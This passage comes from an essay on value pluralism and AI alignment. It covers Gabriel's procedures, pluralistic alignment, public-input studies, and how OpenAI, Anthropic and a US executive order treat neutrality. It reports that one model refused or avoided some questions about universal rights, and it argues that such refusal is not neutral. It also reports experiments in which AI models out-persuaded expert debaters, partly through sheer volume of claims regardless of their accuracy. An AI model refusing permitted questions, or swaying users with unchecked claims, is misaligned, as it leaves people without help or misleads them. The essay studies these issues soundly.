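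Published codes of AI ethics have a similar problem. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents that converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were poorly represented. A rule requiring an assistant to be fair doesn't help the woman and her brother decide who should look after their father.

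Gabriel's second procedure applies Rawls's original position to AI. People choose the AI's principles behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides from them who they are and what they believe. Gabriel thinks they would want safe systems and probably some human control. They might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off. The main difficulty is that their choice depends on what forms AI will take, which nobody knows.

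*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) reports five studies of a simplified veil of ignorance, in which about 2,500 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that could help members of a group. Those who didn't know their own position were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off member first, and more likely to keep to their choice once they knew how it affected them. These results are encouraging about dividing resources, but they are weak evidence about conflicts between ways of life, because the participants still knew their religion and their views on family life.

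The third procedure is *social choice*, which combines people's views by adding up their preferences or holding a vote. Suppose three equally large groups are deciding what an assistant should do when users ask about marriage. The first group prefers that it recommend an answer, then that it survey the range of opinions, then that it stay silent. The second prefers a survey, then silence, then a recommendation. The third thinks God has settled the matter. It prefers silence, then a recommendation, and likes a survey least because that would present what it sees as the truth as one option among several.

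Two of the three groups prefer a recommendation to a survey, two prefer a survey to silence, and two prefer silence to a recommendation. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking violates some condition that seems mild and reasonable.

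Gabriel still sees value in voting and discussion, because they can give principles a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument can't. But somebody must decide who votes, and whether countries or individuals count equally. A majority can also vote to have everyone's assistant recommend the majority's way of life, so voting and discussion, Gabriel's third procedure, probably need limits from the other two.

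### Fair treatment of claims

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two common goals for AI: following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They think both give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it affects, including people with different values.

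Suppose a father asks an assistant to search his adult daughter's messages and find out whom she is seeing. The assistant could do exactly what he intends and be honest and very helpful to him, but the daughter has a claim to privacy even though she isn't the user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests settling such cases by principles that set out each party's claims, and says that a society should choose these principles through fair deliberation and actively endorse them. Gabriel and Keeling likewise propose aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes. The principles can vary with the situation, so a parent might have a stronger claim to see a six-year-old's messages.

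Their approach explains what is wrong with a system that serves its user perfectly at somebody else's expense. It also faces the same difficulties as public justification. The father may reject any process that gives his daughter an equal say, because he believes that parents should choose for their children. Gabriel and Keeling can reply, as liberals do about the state, that his claim to live by his beliefs doesn't extend to running her life. That seems right, but it is a judgement about whose claims count, which people have to make before the process can begin.

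### What we would want if we knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI system should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. In the definition Gabriel quotes, this is what we would want if we were better informed, thought faster, had become the people we hope to be and had matured further together. The system would predict how people's wishes would develop under these conditions and act on the wishes that were compatible with each other.

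The proposal avoids tying AI to our present mistakes. A slaveholding society that used it would not necessarily get an AI that protected slavery, because its members might have rejected slavery if they had understood it better. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, also think Gabriel dismisses idealised preferences too quickly.

But people's wishes may conflict, however much they learn. If Berlin was right, a soldier and a monk could know everything relevant and still want different lives. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that careful versions of the proposal treat uncertainty about our extrapolated wishes as a reason for the system to be cautious. This caution makes the system safer but less useful on the questions that divide us.

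The prediction is also hard to check. If the system told the woman that a wiser version of her would put her father in a care home, she could hardly prove it wrong. Vermeule's ruler expects citizens to be grateful later, and a system that acted on extrapolated wishes would rely in much the same way on approval that people have not yet given. This is more acceptable if people can refuse the result, but then their present wishes still decide what happens.

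### Living together without agreeing

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but give their own opinions, reject convergence on shared values as an aim. They think some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to reflect. They believe diverse societies hold together mostly through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise. They would ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

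They propose four principles. A system's behaviour should fit its context, because a joke that suits a comedy writer may be out of place in technical support. Communities should be able to adapt their systems to their own norms, within limits set by the wider society. Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval after release. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over them, so that no single body controls them. A company could still provide one general model with basic safety rules, and others would adapt that model.

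This is close to Gray's modus vivendi and has the same weak point. If a strict religious community may adapt its members' assistant, its elders could have the assistant tell a 17-year-old that she must marry the man they have chosen, even though she may not share the community's norms. Leibo and colleagues would keep the wider society's limits, and they deny that every norm is acceptable. But to protect her, those limits must include her right to seek advice elsewhere and to leave, which is a fairly liberal value to impose on a community that rejects it. They answer the charge of relativism by arguing that methods of managing conflict can be better or worse even if no set of norms is objectively right. But a community that marries off its daughters without open conflict would do well by that standard, so preventing conflict can't be the only one.

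Defenders of neutrality are more persuasive about concentrated power. If no company or system can impose its values everywhere, a mistake about values does less damage. People who believe in one true morality also have reason to want this protection, since someone with a false morality might get control first.

### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

*Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI systems to serve people with different values. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms. An *Overton-pluralistic* system sets out every reasonable answer to a question. (The "Overton window" is the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.) A *steerably pluralistic* system can answer faithfully from a particular perspective, such as a religion or a school of thought. A *distributionally pluralistic* system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

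Suppose 100 people ask an assistant whether they should take in a frail parent. Sixty believe adult children should do so. Thirty think parents and children should live separately and pay for care if necessary. The other ten think the family's elders should decide. The developer could give everyone the majority's answer or use one of the three pluralistic methods.

| What the system does | The 60 | The 30 | The 10 | Who loses |
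|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the majority's answer | All get their own view | None do | None do | Both minorities |
| Samples answers in proportion | 36 get their own view | 9 do | 1 does | Most of both minorities, and 24 of the majority |
| Sets out all three answers | All get theirs among others | All get theirs among others | All get theirs among others | People who want a recommendation or consider the question closed |
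| Adapts to each user | All get their own view | All do | All do | Relatives whose views the user doesn't share, and users the system misjudges |

Sampling answers in proportion to their support gives fewer people an answer they agree with than majority rule does, although it sounds fairer. If 100 users split 60, 30 and 10 among three answers, each has a 60 per cent chance of getting the first answer, whatever she believes. On average, 36 of the 60 get their own view, as do 9 of the 30 and 1 of the 10, which makes 46 people instead of 60. But the smallest group's view appears in about ten conversations instead of none. The same user might also get opposite answers on different days. Sampling is much better suited to predicting a survey, where the majority's answer alone would wrongly suggest that everyone agreed.

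Randomness can be fair in other cases. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* uses John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in automated decisions. If two equally frail people need the last place in a care home, a lottery respects both claims. But sharing an opinion with more people doesn't give the 60 a stronger claim to good advice than the 10, so proportional sampling measures popularity rather than the strength of people's claims.

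Setting out all three answers seems best for a user who hasn't made up her mind. But which answers the system should include depends on which count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count those with suggestive but inconclusive evidence and those that "significant swaths" of the population would accept. They suggest that developers might poll people and set a minimum level of support. A threshold of 15 per cent would exclude the view of the ten who would ask the elders. If popularity were the only test, widespread contempt for a minority could count as reasonable, as it did for Devlin's jury. Developers can filter out such answers, but then they are deciding which views deserve to be included.

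Giving each answer equal space can also mislead people about how much support each one has. Sorensen and colleagues suggest adding the level of support or certainty, but telling people that 60 per cent favour taking a parent in may pressure someone who doesn't want to. Vicki Frost, who objected to her children's reading books, would not have regarded a list of options as neutral on a question she believed the Bible had answered.

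A system that adapts to each user seems able to please everyone, as long as it knows what they think. But if it guesses from their nationality or religion, it will treat some people as typical members of groups they disagree with. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of organisations, found that in one domain, models could reach similarly accurate answers while differing greatly in how well they followed an organisation's own way of deciding. An assistant might likewise tell a Confucian to take in her father for reasons that have nothing to do with Confucianism, then advise her badly in a less familiar case.

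Adaptation fails completely when people have to act together. The woman's assistant may tell her that her father should move in with her, while her brother's tells him that a care home is best. Each gets support for a view they already had, but their father can live in only one place. If the siblings share a system that makes the arrangements, it has to follow one plan. Pluralistic alignment can give people different answers, but shared decisions still require common rules and a fair way to choose them. The father should also have a say.

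### Asking the public

Several developers and researchers have asked the public what those rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well in tests of language and mathematics. But the organisers looked for statements with support across different groups of voters, so the method worked best where people already agreed.

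For the PRISM project, published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rate the answers. The models' rankings depended partly on which people rated them. A company that collects ratings mainly in one country can therefore favour that country's values without meaning to.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), supported by an OpenAI programme on democratic input, asked 500 Americans about three divisive cases, including advice on abortion. A chatbot interviewed them about what they thought mattered in each case, and they then judged which values were wiser. About 89 per cent thought the result fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Asking people what they care about may reveal more agreement than asking for a verdict. An opponent and a supporter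 of abortion could both want a frightened girl to have someone she trusts, though they would still disagree about what that person should tell her.

Larger studies followed in 2025. Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If all the answers are similar, people's choices between them can't reveal what they would have liked instead. The researchers therefore collected almost 200,000 new comparisons using more varied answers. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers. Their judgments largely agreed with the company's own rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they didn't. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes learning principles from people's reasons and values as well as from their choices.

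Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and *constitutional AI*, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. They argue that none of these methods gives enough reason to think its answer to a controversial moral question is correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose that answer. An elected parliament can also get moral questions wrong, but citizens can vote it out. People who take part in a company's survey have no such power over its directors, and the company usually decides which questions to ask and which answers to adopt.

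Even an independent body that had to adopt the results would need to protect minorities. In a sample of 1,000 people from the invented population, about 100 would want the family's elders to decide. That is enough people for researchers to learn why the elders' judgement matters to them, but this group would lose every vote on what the assistant should recommend.

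## Can an AI system be neutral in what it says about how to live?

A company could avoid voting on what its assistant should recommend by having it recommend nothing. Suppose a 24-year-old woman has grown up in a strict religious community. She works in her uncle's bakery and still believes in God, but she finds the rules about dress and marriage harder to bear every year. If she leaves, her parents will probably stop speaking to her. She asks an AI assistant whether she should go.

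### Four answers to one question

If a woman asks an AI assistant whether to leave her religious community, the assistant could refuse on the ground that it doesn't give advice about religion. This keeps a distant company out of the community's affairs. But she will then ask someone else, and the people closest to her all want her to stay. If she had grown up in a secular family and were thinking of joining the community, the same refusal would leave her with relatives who wanted to talk her out of it. Refusal therefore favours the people who already influence her. It may also keep useful facts from her, such as where she could sleep if she left.

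The assistant could instead survey the options, describing the freedom and the loneliness that former members report, the sense of purpose that others find in staying, and what the religion teaches about people who leave. This would help her if she is undecided. But a survey treats staying and leaving as options of the same kind, which her elders deny, and the assistant still has to decide how many arguments to give each side.

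A third response is to help her according to her own beliefs and values. Since she still believes in God, the assistant might help her separate what she thinks God requires from what the community merely expects, or look for a less strict congregation. If a neighbour prized obedience, the assistant would help them stay. But the woman's beliefs and values came partly from the community, and they may vary depending on whether she asks after a quarrel with her father or after a cousin's wedding. This response also assumes that the decision is hers to make, which liberals accept but her elders may not.

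Finally, the assistant could recommend that she leave. A friend might say the same and be right, but a friend knows her and will still be around afterwards. An assistant that gave this advice to everyone in her position could empty a religious village without anyone having decided that this should happen, and telling them all to stay would be no better.

None of these responses is neutral in its effects. The first three can be neutral in their justification, because a company can choose any of them without judging strict religious life. A recommendation can be neutral in this way only if it relies entirely on aims she has already stated.

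In Habermas's terms, whether she is free to leave is a moral question, and the assistant can tell her plainly that she is, but whether leaving would be good for her is an ethical one. If her father has threatened to lock her in, the assistant should urge her to get to safety, whatever anyone thinks of the religion. Otherwise the third response seems best, as long as the assistant also raises what she may have overlooked, including what she would lose by leaving. The Beutelsbach rules set a similar standard for teachers.

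### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI first published rules for its models in May 2024. By default, the models were to take an objective point of view and not try to change anyone's mind. The February 2025 version included a group of principles called "Seek the truth together", under which models should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda, but no idea is inherently off limits. On this view, refusing to discuss the woman's question merely because it concerns religion would be a failure.

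Objectivity is only a default, however. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order of authority since September 2025 as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the objective point of view as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version, so a user can override it by asking for a one-sided case. A church could presumably also build a counselling app on the same model and have it speak from the church's faith.

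OpenAI takes substantive positions too. In the general principles of its *Model Spec* (2025), it aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and describes the assistant as a tool that empowers them. Raz would approve, but the woman's elders could complain that the tool empowers her against them. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section on respecting people's ties to the wider world, which discourages language that might isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. This is also a view about what a good life contains, though few people will object to it. It doesn't settle the woman's case, since she would lose most of her ties if she left, and staying might keep her from forming others.

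In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should encourage them to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk of harm. If the woman were 16, her parents might be the people she was afraid of, so the assistant's choice of which adults to suggest would matter a great deal. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If the woman writes that everyone who leaves ends up alone, the assistant should not simply accept it. Correcting her would make leaving look easier and so affect her choice, but it would not be a sign of bias.

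OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company does not want to act as a broad judge of morality. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but OpenAI already makes some moral judgements when it decides which rules users cannot change.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all have to serve people with opposing convictions. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. It should avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Claude should also help people on their own terms and be wary of flattening the differences between them, which comes close to the third response to the woman.

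Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults, and Anthropic may add guidelines on particular subjects. But Anthropic says these guidelines should never conflict with the constitution, and that its deeper intention is for Claude to behave safely and ethically. Neutrality is therefore part of a larger ethical outlook that Anthropic chose. Anthropic also acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, so anyone who wants to know how Claude treats the woman has to test it.

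Both companies mostly promise neutrality of aim and treatment. They could not promise neutrality of effect, because a clear and accurate answer will sometimes change a user's mind.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires models to be nonpartisan tools, and developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into their output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

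This is mainly neutrality of aim. The second principle forbids developers to slant a model on purpose. It apparently does not cover an unintended slant from the training data, though the first principle may. The exception for visible judgements is also generous. A model that openly argued from a Catholic or feminist point of view might satisfy the order, even though one that hid a milder preference would not.

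The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum of 11 December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies how to apply the order. They must write both principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. Vendors must supply documents, such as a summary of the model's training and risks, and give users a way to report violations. An agency may also ask for the instructions the model receives before a conversation, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another country's rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

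The rules do not apply to national security systems, although the office encourages agencies to follow them there where practicable. They also exempt AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise. The order allows for technical limitations, according to ETO AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*.

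The government's reasons for the order are less neutral than the order's wording. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet, says the order protects Americans from output that sacrifices accuracy to "ideologies like diversity, equity, and inclusion (DEI)". Many Americans hold those values, and the fact sheet singles them out as the bias to remove. A rule can be fair even if its sponsors have one target in mind, and the order would equally forbid a hidden conservative slant. But officials decide what counts as an ideological judgement, and a company that wants federal contracts has reason to guess what those officials would dislike.

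### If full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model could be completely neutral. In their view, neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Moderation between left and right is also a political position, and doing nothing tends to help the stronger side. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

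They add that people with opinions write the training data and rate the answers. A model's output is also partly random, so even a model that was neutral on average could give a particular user a slanted answer.

These arguments are strongest against neutrality of effect. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance. Their point about intentions is also weaker for AI companies than for legislators, because a company's training instructions are often recorded and an inspector could read them. The point about moderation does show that an assistant that always takes a position between opposing views favours people with moderate views.

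Fisher and colleagues borrow Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies them to the woman's question.

| Scope | Technique | What it means for her | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The assistant won't discuss it | She may miss information she needs |
| One answer | Avoidance | It describes the community but not her decision | It may frustrate her or hint at a view |
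| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The label doesn't remove the influence |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | She gets the answer anyone else would | It ignores her circumstances |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It reasons from her own outlook | It may entrench what she already thinks |
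| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | They may sway her anyway |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | She can consult systems that lean different ways | Most current models lean the same way |

Uniform and reflective neutrality can conflict, since the woman and her obedient neighbour should get the same answer under uniform neutrality but different answers under reflective neutrality. Both are forms of equal treatment, and choosing between them is like the city's choice between equal sums for each pursuit and equal sums for each resident. Uniform answers seem right for questions of fact, such as whether an adult may legally leave, while answers about what would make a life worthwhile can reasonably depend more on who is asking.

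Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" as one transparency technique. It would describe a model's leanings on, for example, economic and social questions, so that users could make more informed choices. But they cite evidence that biased models influence people's political decisions even when people know about the bias, so labelling alone cannot solve the problem.

### Measuring political slant

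Fisher and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1 on 44 questions about voting, 48 about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and 150 about political opinions, each in 20 wordings. The test included harmful requests and questions about conspiracy theories as well. The researchers decided beforehand which technique suited each type, such as answering directly on voting and rights, and presenting several reasonable views on political questions.

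GPT-4o came closest to what the researchers wanted. It gave several views on 99.3 per cent of the political opinion questions, while R1 took a side without saying so on about 21 per cent and Llama on about 8 per cent. Claude was the most cautious. It gave a range of views on 68.8 per cent of the questions about universal rights and avoided another 16.7 per cent. The Universal Declaration includes the freedom to change one's religion. If a woman asked whether she had that freedom, a survey of opinions would be a poor answer, because it would present a moral question as an ethical one.

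GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 answers from each set of questions, and the agreement rate was only 75 per cent. The models are also old, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The study is therefore less useful as a guide to which model to trust now than as evidence that models handle moral and political questions differently.

In November 2025 Anthropic published its own automated test of even-handedness, with thousands of prompts covering hundreds of political stances. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic wants Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* gives scores of 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic judged Sonnet 4.5 about as even-handed as Grok 4 and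 Gemini, and more so than GPT-5 and Llama 4.

A company can be expected to do well on a test it designed if it also trains its models towards the same goal. Anthropic partly addresses this by releasing the test so that others can repeat it, and its own models did not come first. The Decoder is more sceptical. It notes that a neutral answer, as Anthropic defines it, can include a line about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", and concludes that the company is adjusting Claude to current political demands. Fortune likewise presents the announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign. Anthropic may be both responding to political pressure and making its model fairer to conservatives.

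Users' ratings of slant would help, because an assistant that half the public distrusts has a problem regardless of its test results. But perceived slant can differ from real slant. Fisher and colleagues report that people prefer models that reinforce their views, so some users may see bias in an answer that merely disagrees with them.

### Bias between ways of life

Developers test models for political slant more than for bias between ways of life, and the results of the first kind of test are a poor guide to the second kind of bias. American Democrats and Republicans both tend to admire people who work hard and choose their own path. A model could treat the two parties fairly and still assume that adults should choose whom to marry, should leave home, and should look for fulfilment in a job. Elders who reject those assumptions would find the model biased on the questions that matter to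 them.

A better test would reverse the direction of the choice. One user could say she wants to leave a strict community for a job in the city, and another could say she wants to do the reverse. Testers could then check whether the assistant congratulates the first on her courage but warns the second about losing her independence. They could do the same with a lawyer who wants to stay at home with his children and a stay-at-home father who wants to become a lawyer, or with a couple moving into or out of a parents' house.

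An assistant's answers about different ways of life need not match exactly. It should warn people about a community that confiscates its members' passports, even though it wouldn't give that warning about an ordinary employer. But an assistant that keeps asking people who choose tradition whether they feel under pressure, and never asks those who abandon it, is treating one way of life as the normal one.

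Existing studies of users in many countries address this only indirectly. Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers vary much less than people's preferences, so a user whose outlook on family or religion is uncommon among the people who train models may never see an answer that starts from it. But neither their survey nor the PRISM project shows which ways of life the models favour.

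### How far can a conversation move people?

A slant matters more if conversations with AI change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

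Ordinary people shifted others' opinions by 4.7 points compared with the control group, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. After coaching that let them practise against the AI, the debaters were still about four points behind.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants' sense that someone had made things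 up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These models were trying to persuade, which an assistant that follows OpenAI's or Anthropic's defaults should not do. The participants were also paid to have the conversations, and opinions about policy are probably easier to shift than a faith someone grew up with. But the finding about claims still matters for the survey response, because an assistant that gives the woman twelve arguments for leaving and four for staying may move her even if every sentence is fair. Testers could count the arguments on each side, though equal numbers would not guarantee neutrality, since one side may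 have better arguments.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer can influence public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for. This is another reason not to treat refusal as neutral. An assistant that helps people write the case for leaving religious communities but refuses to write the case for joining them denies one side a very persuasive helper.

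### Do people's views become more alike?

If millions of people put the same question to a few similar models, those people's views might converge. In the persuasion experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was greater with people who were initially less favourable to the proposal. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinions and 3.7 points for someone three quarters of the way up. So if AI argued the same side to both, the gap between their views would end up about five points narrower than if humans had. Part of the difference in AI's advantage may arise because people who already agree have less room to move.

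This would make views more alike only if the assistant pushed everyone the same way. An assistant that reasons from each user's own outlook might instead drive views further apart, making devout users more devout and doubtful users more doubtful. Fisher and colleagues warn that personalised systems can reinforce people's biases and expose them to fewer opposing views. A company that tries to avoid uniformity this way may deepen divisions. The woman and her parents, for example, could use the same assistant and each become more certain that the other was wrong.

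People could also become more uniform in a subtler way, by keeping their different conclusions but learning to reason about them in the same way. If every assistant asks what you want, what you value and what would make you happy, a woman who decides to stay may end up defending obedience as a personal preference, where her grandmother would have called it a duty. Attitude scales like those in the persuasion experiments could miss this change, because the two women might give the same number. One conversation is unlikely to cause it, since the measured effects faded quickly, but we can't infer from those experiments what happens to someone who has talked to the same assistant every evening since she was twelve.
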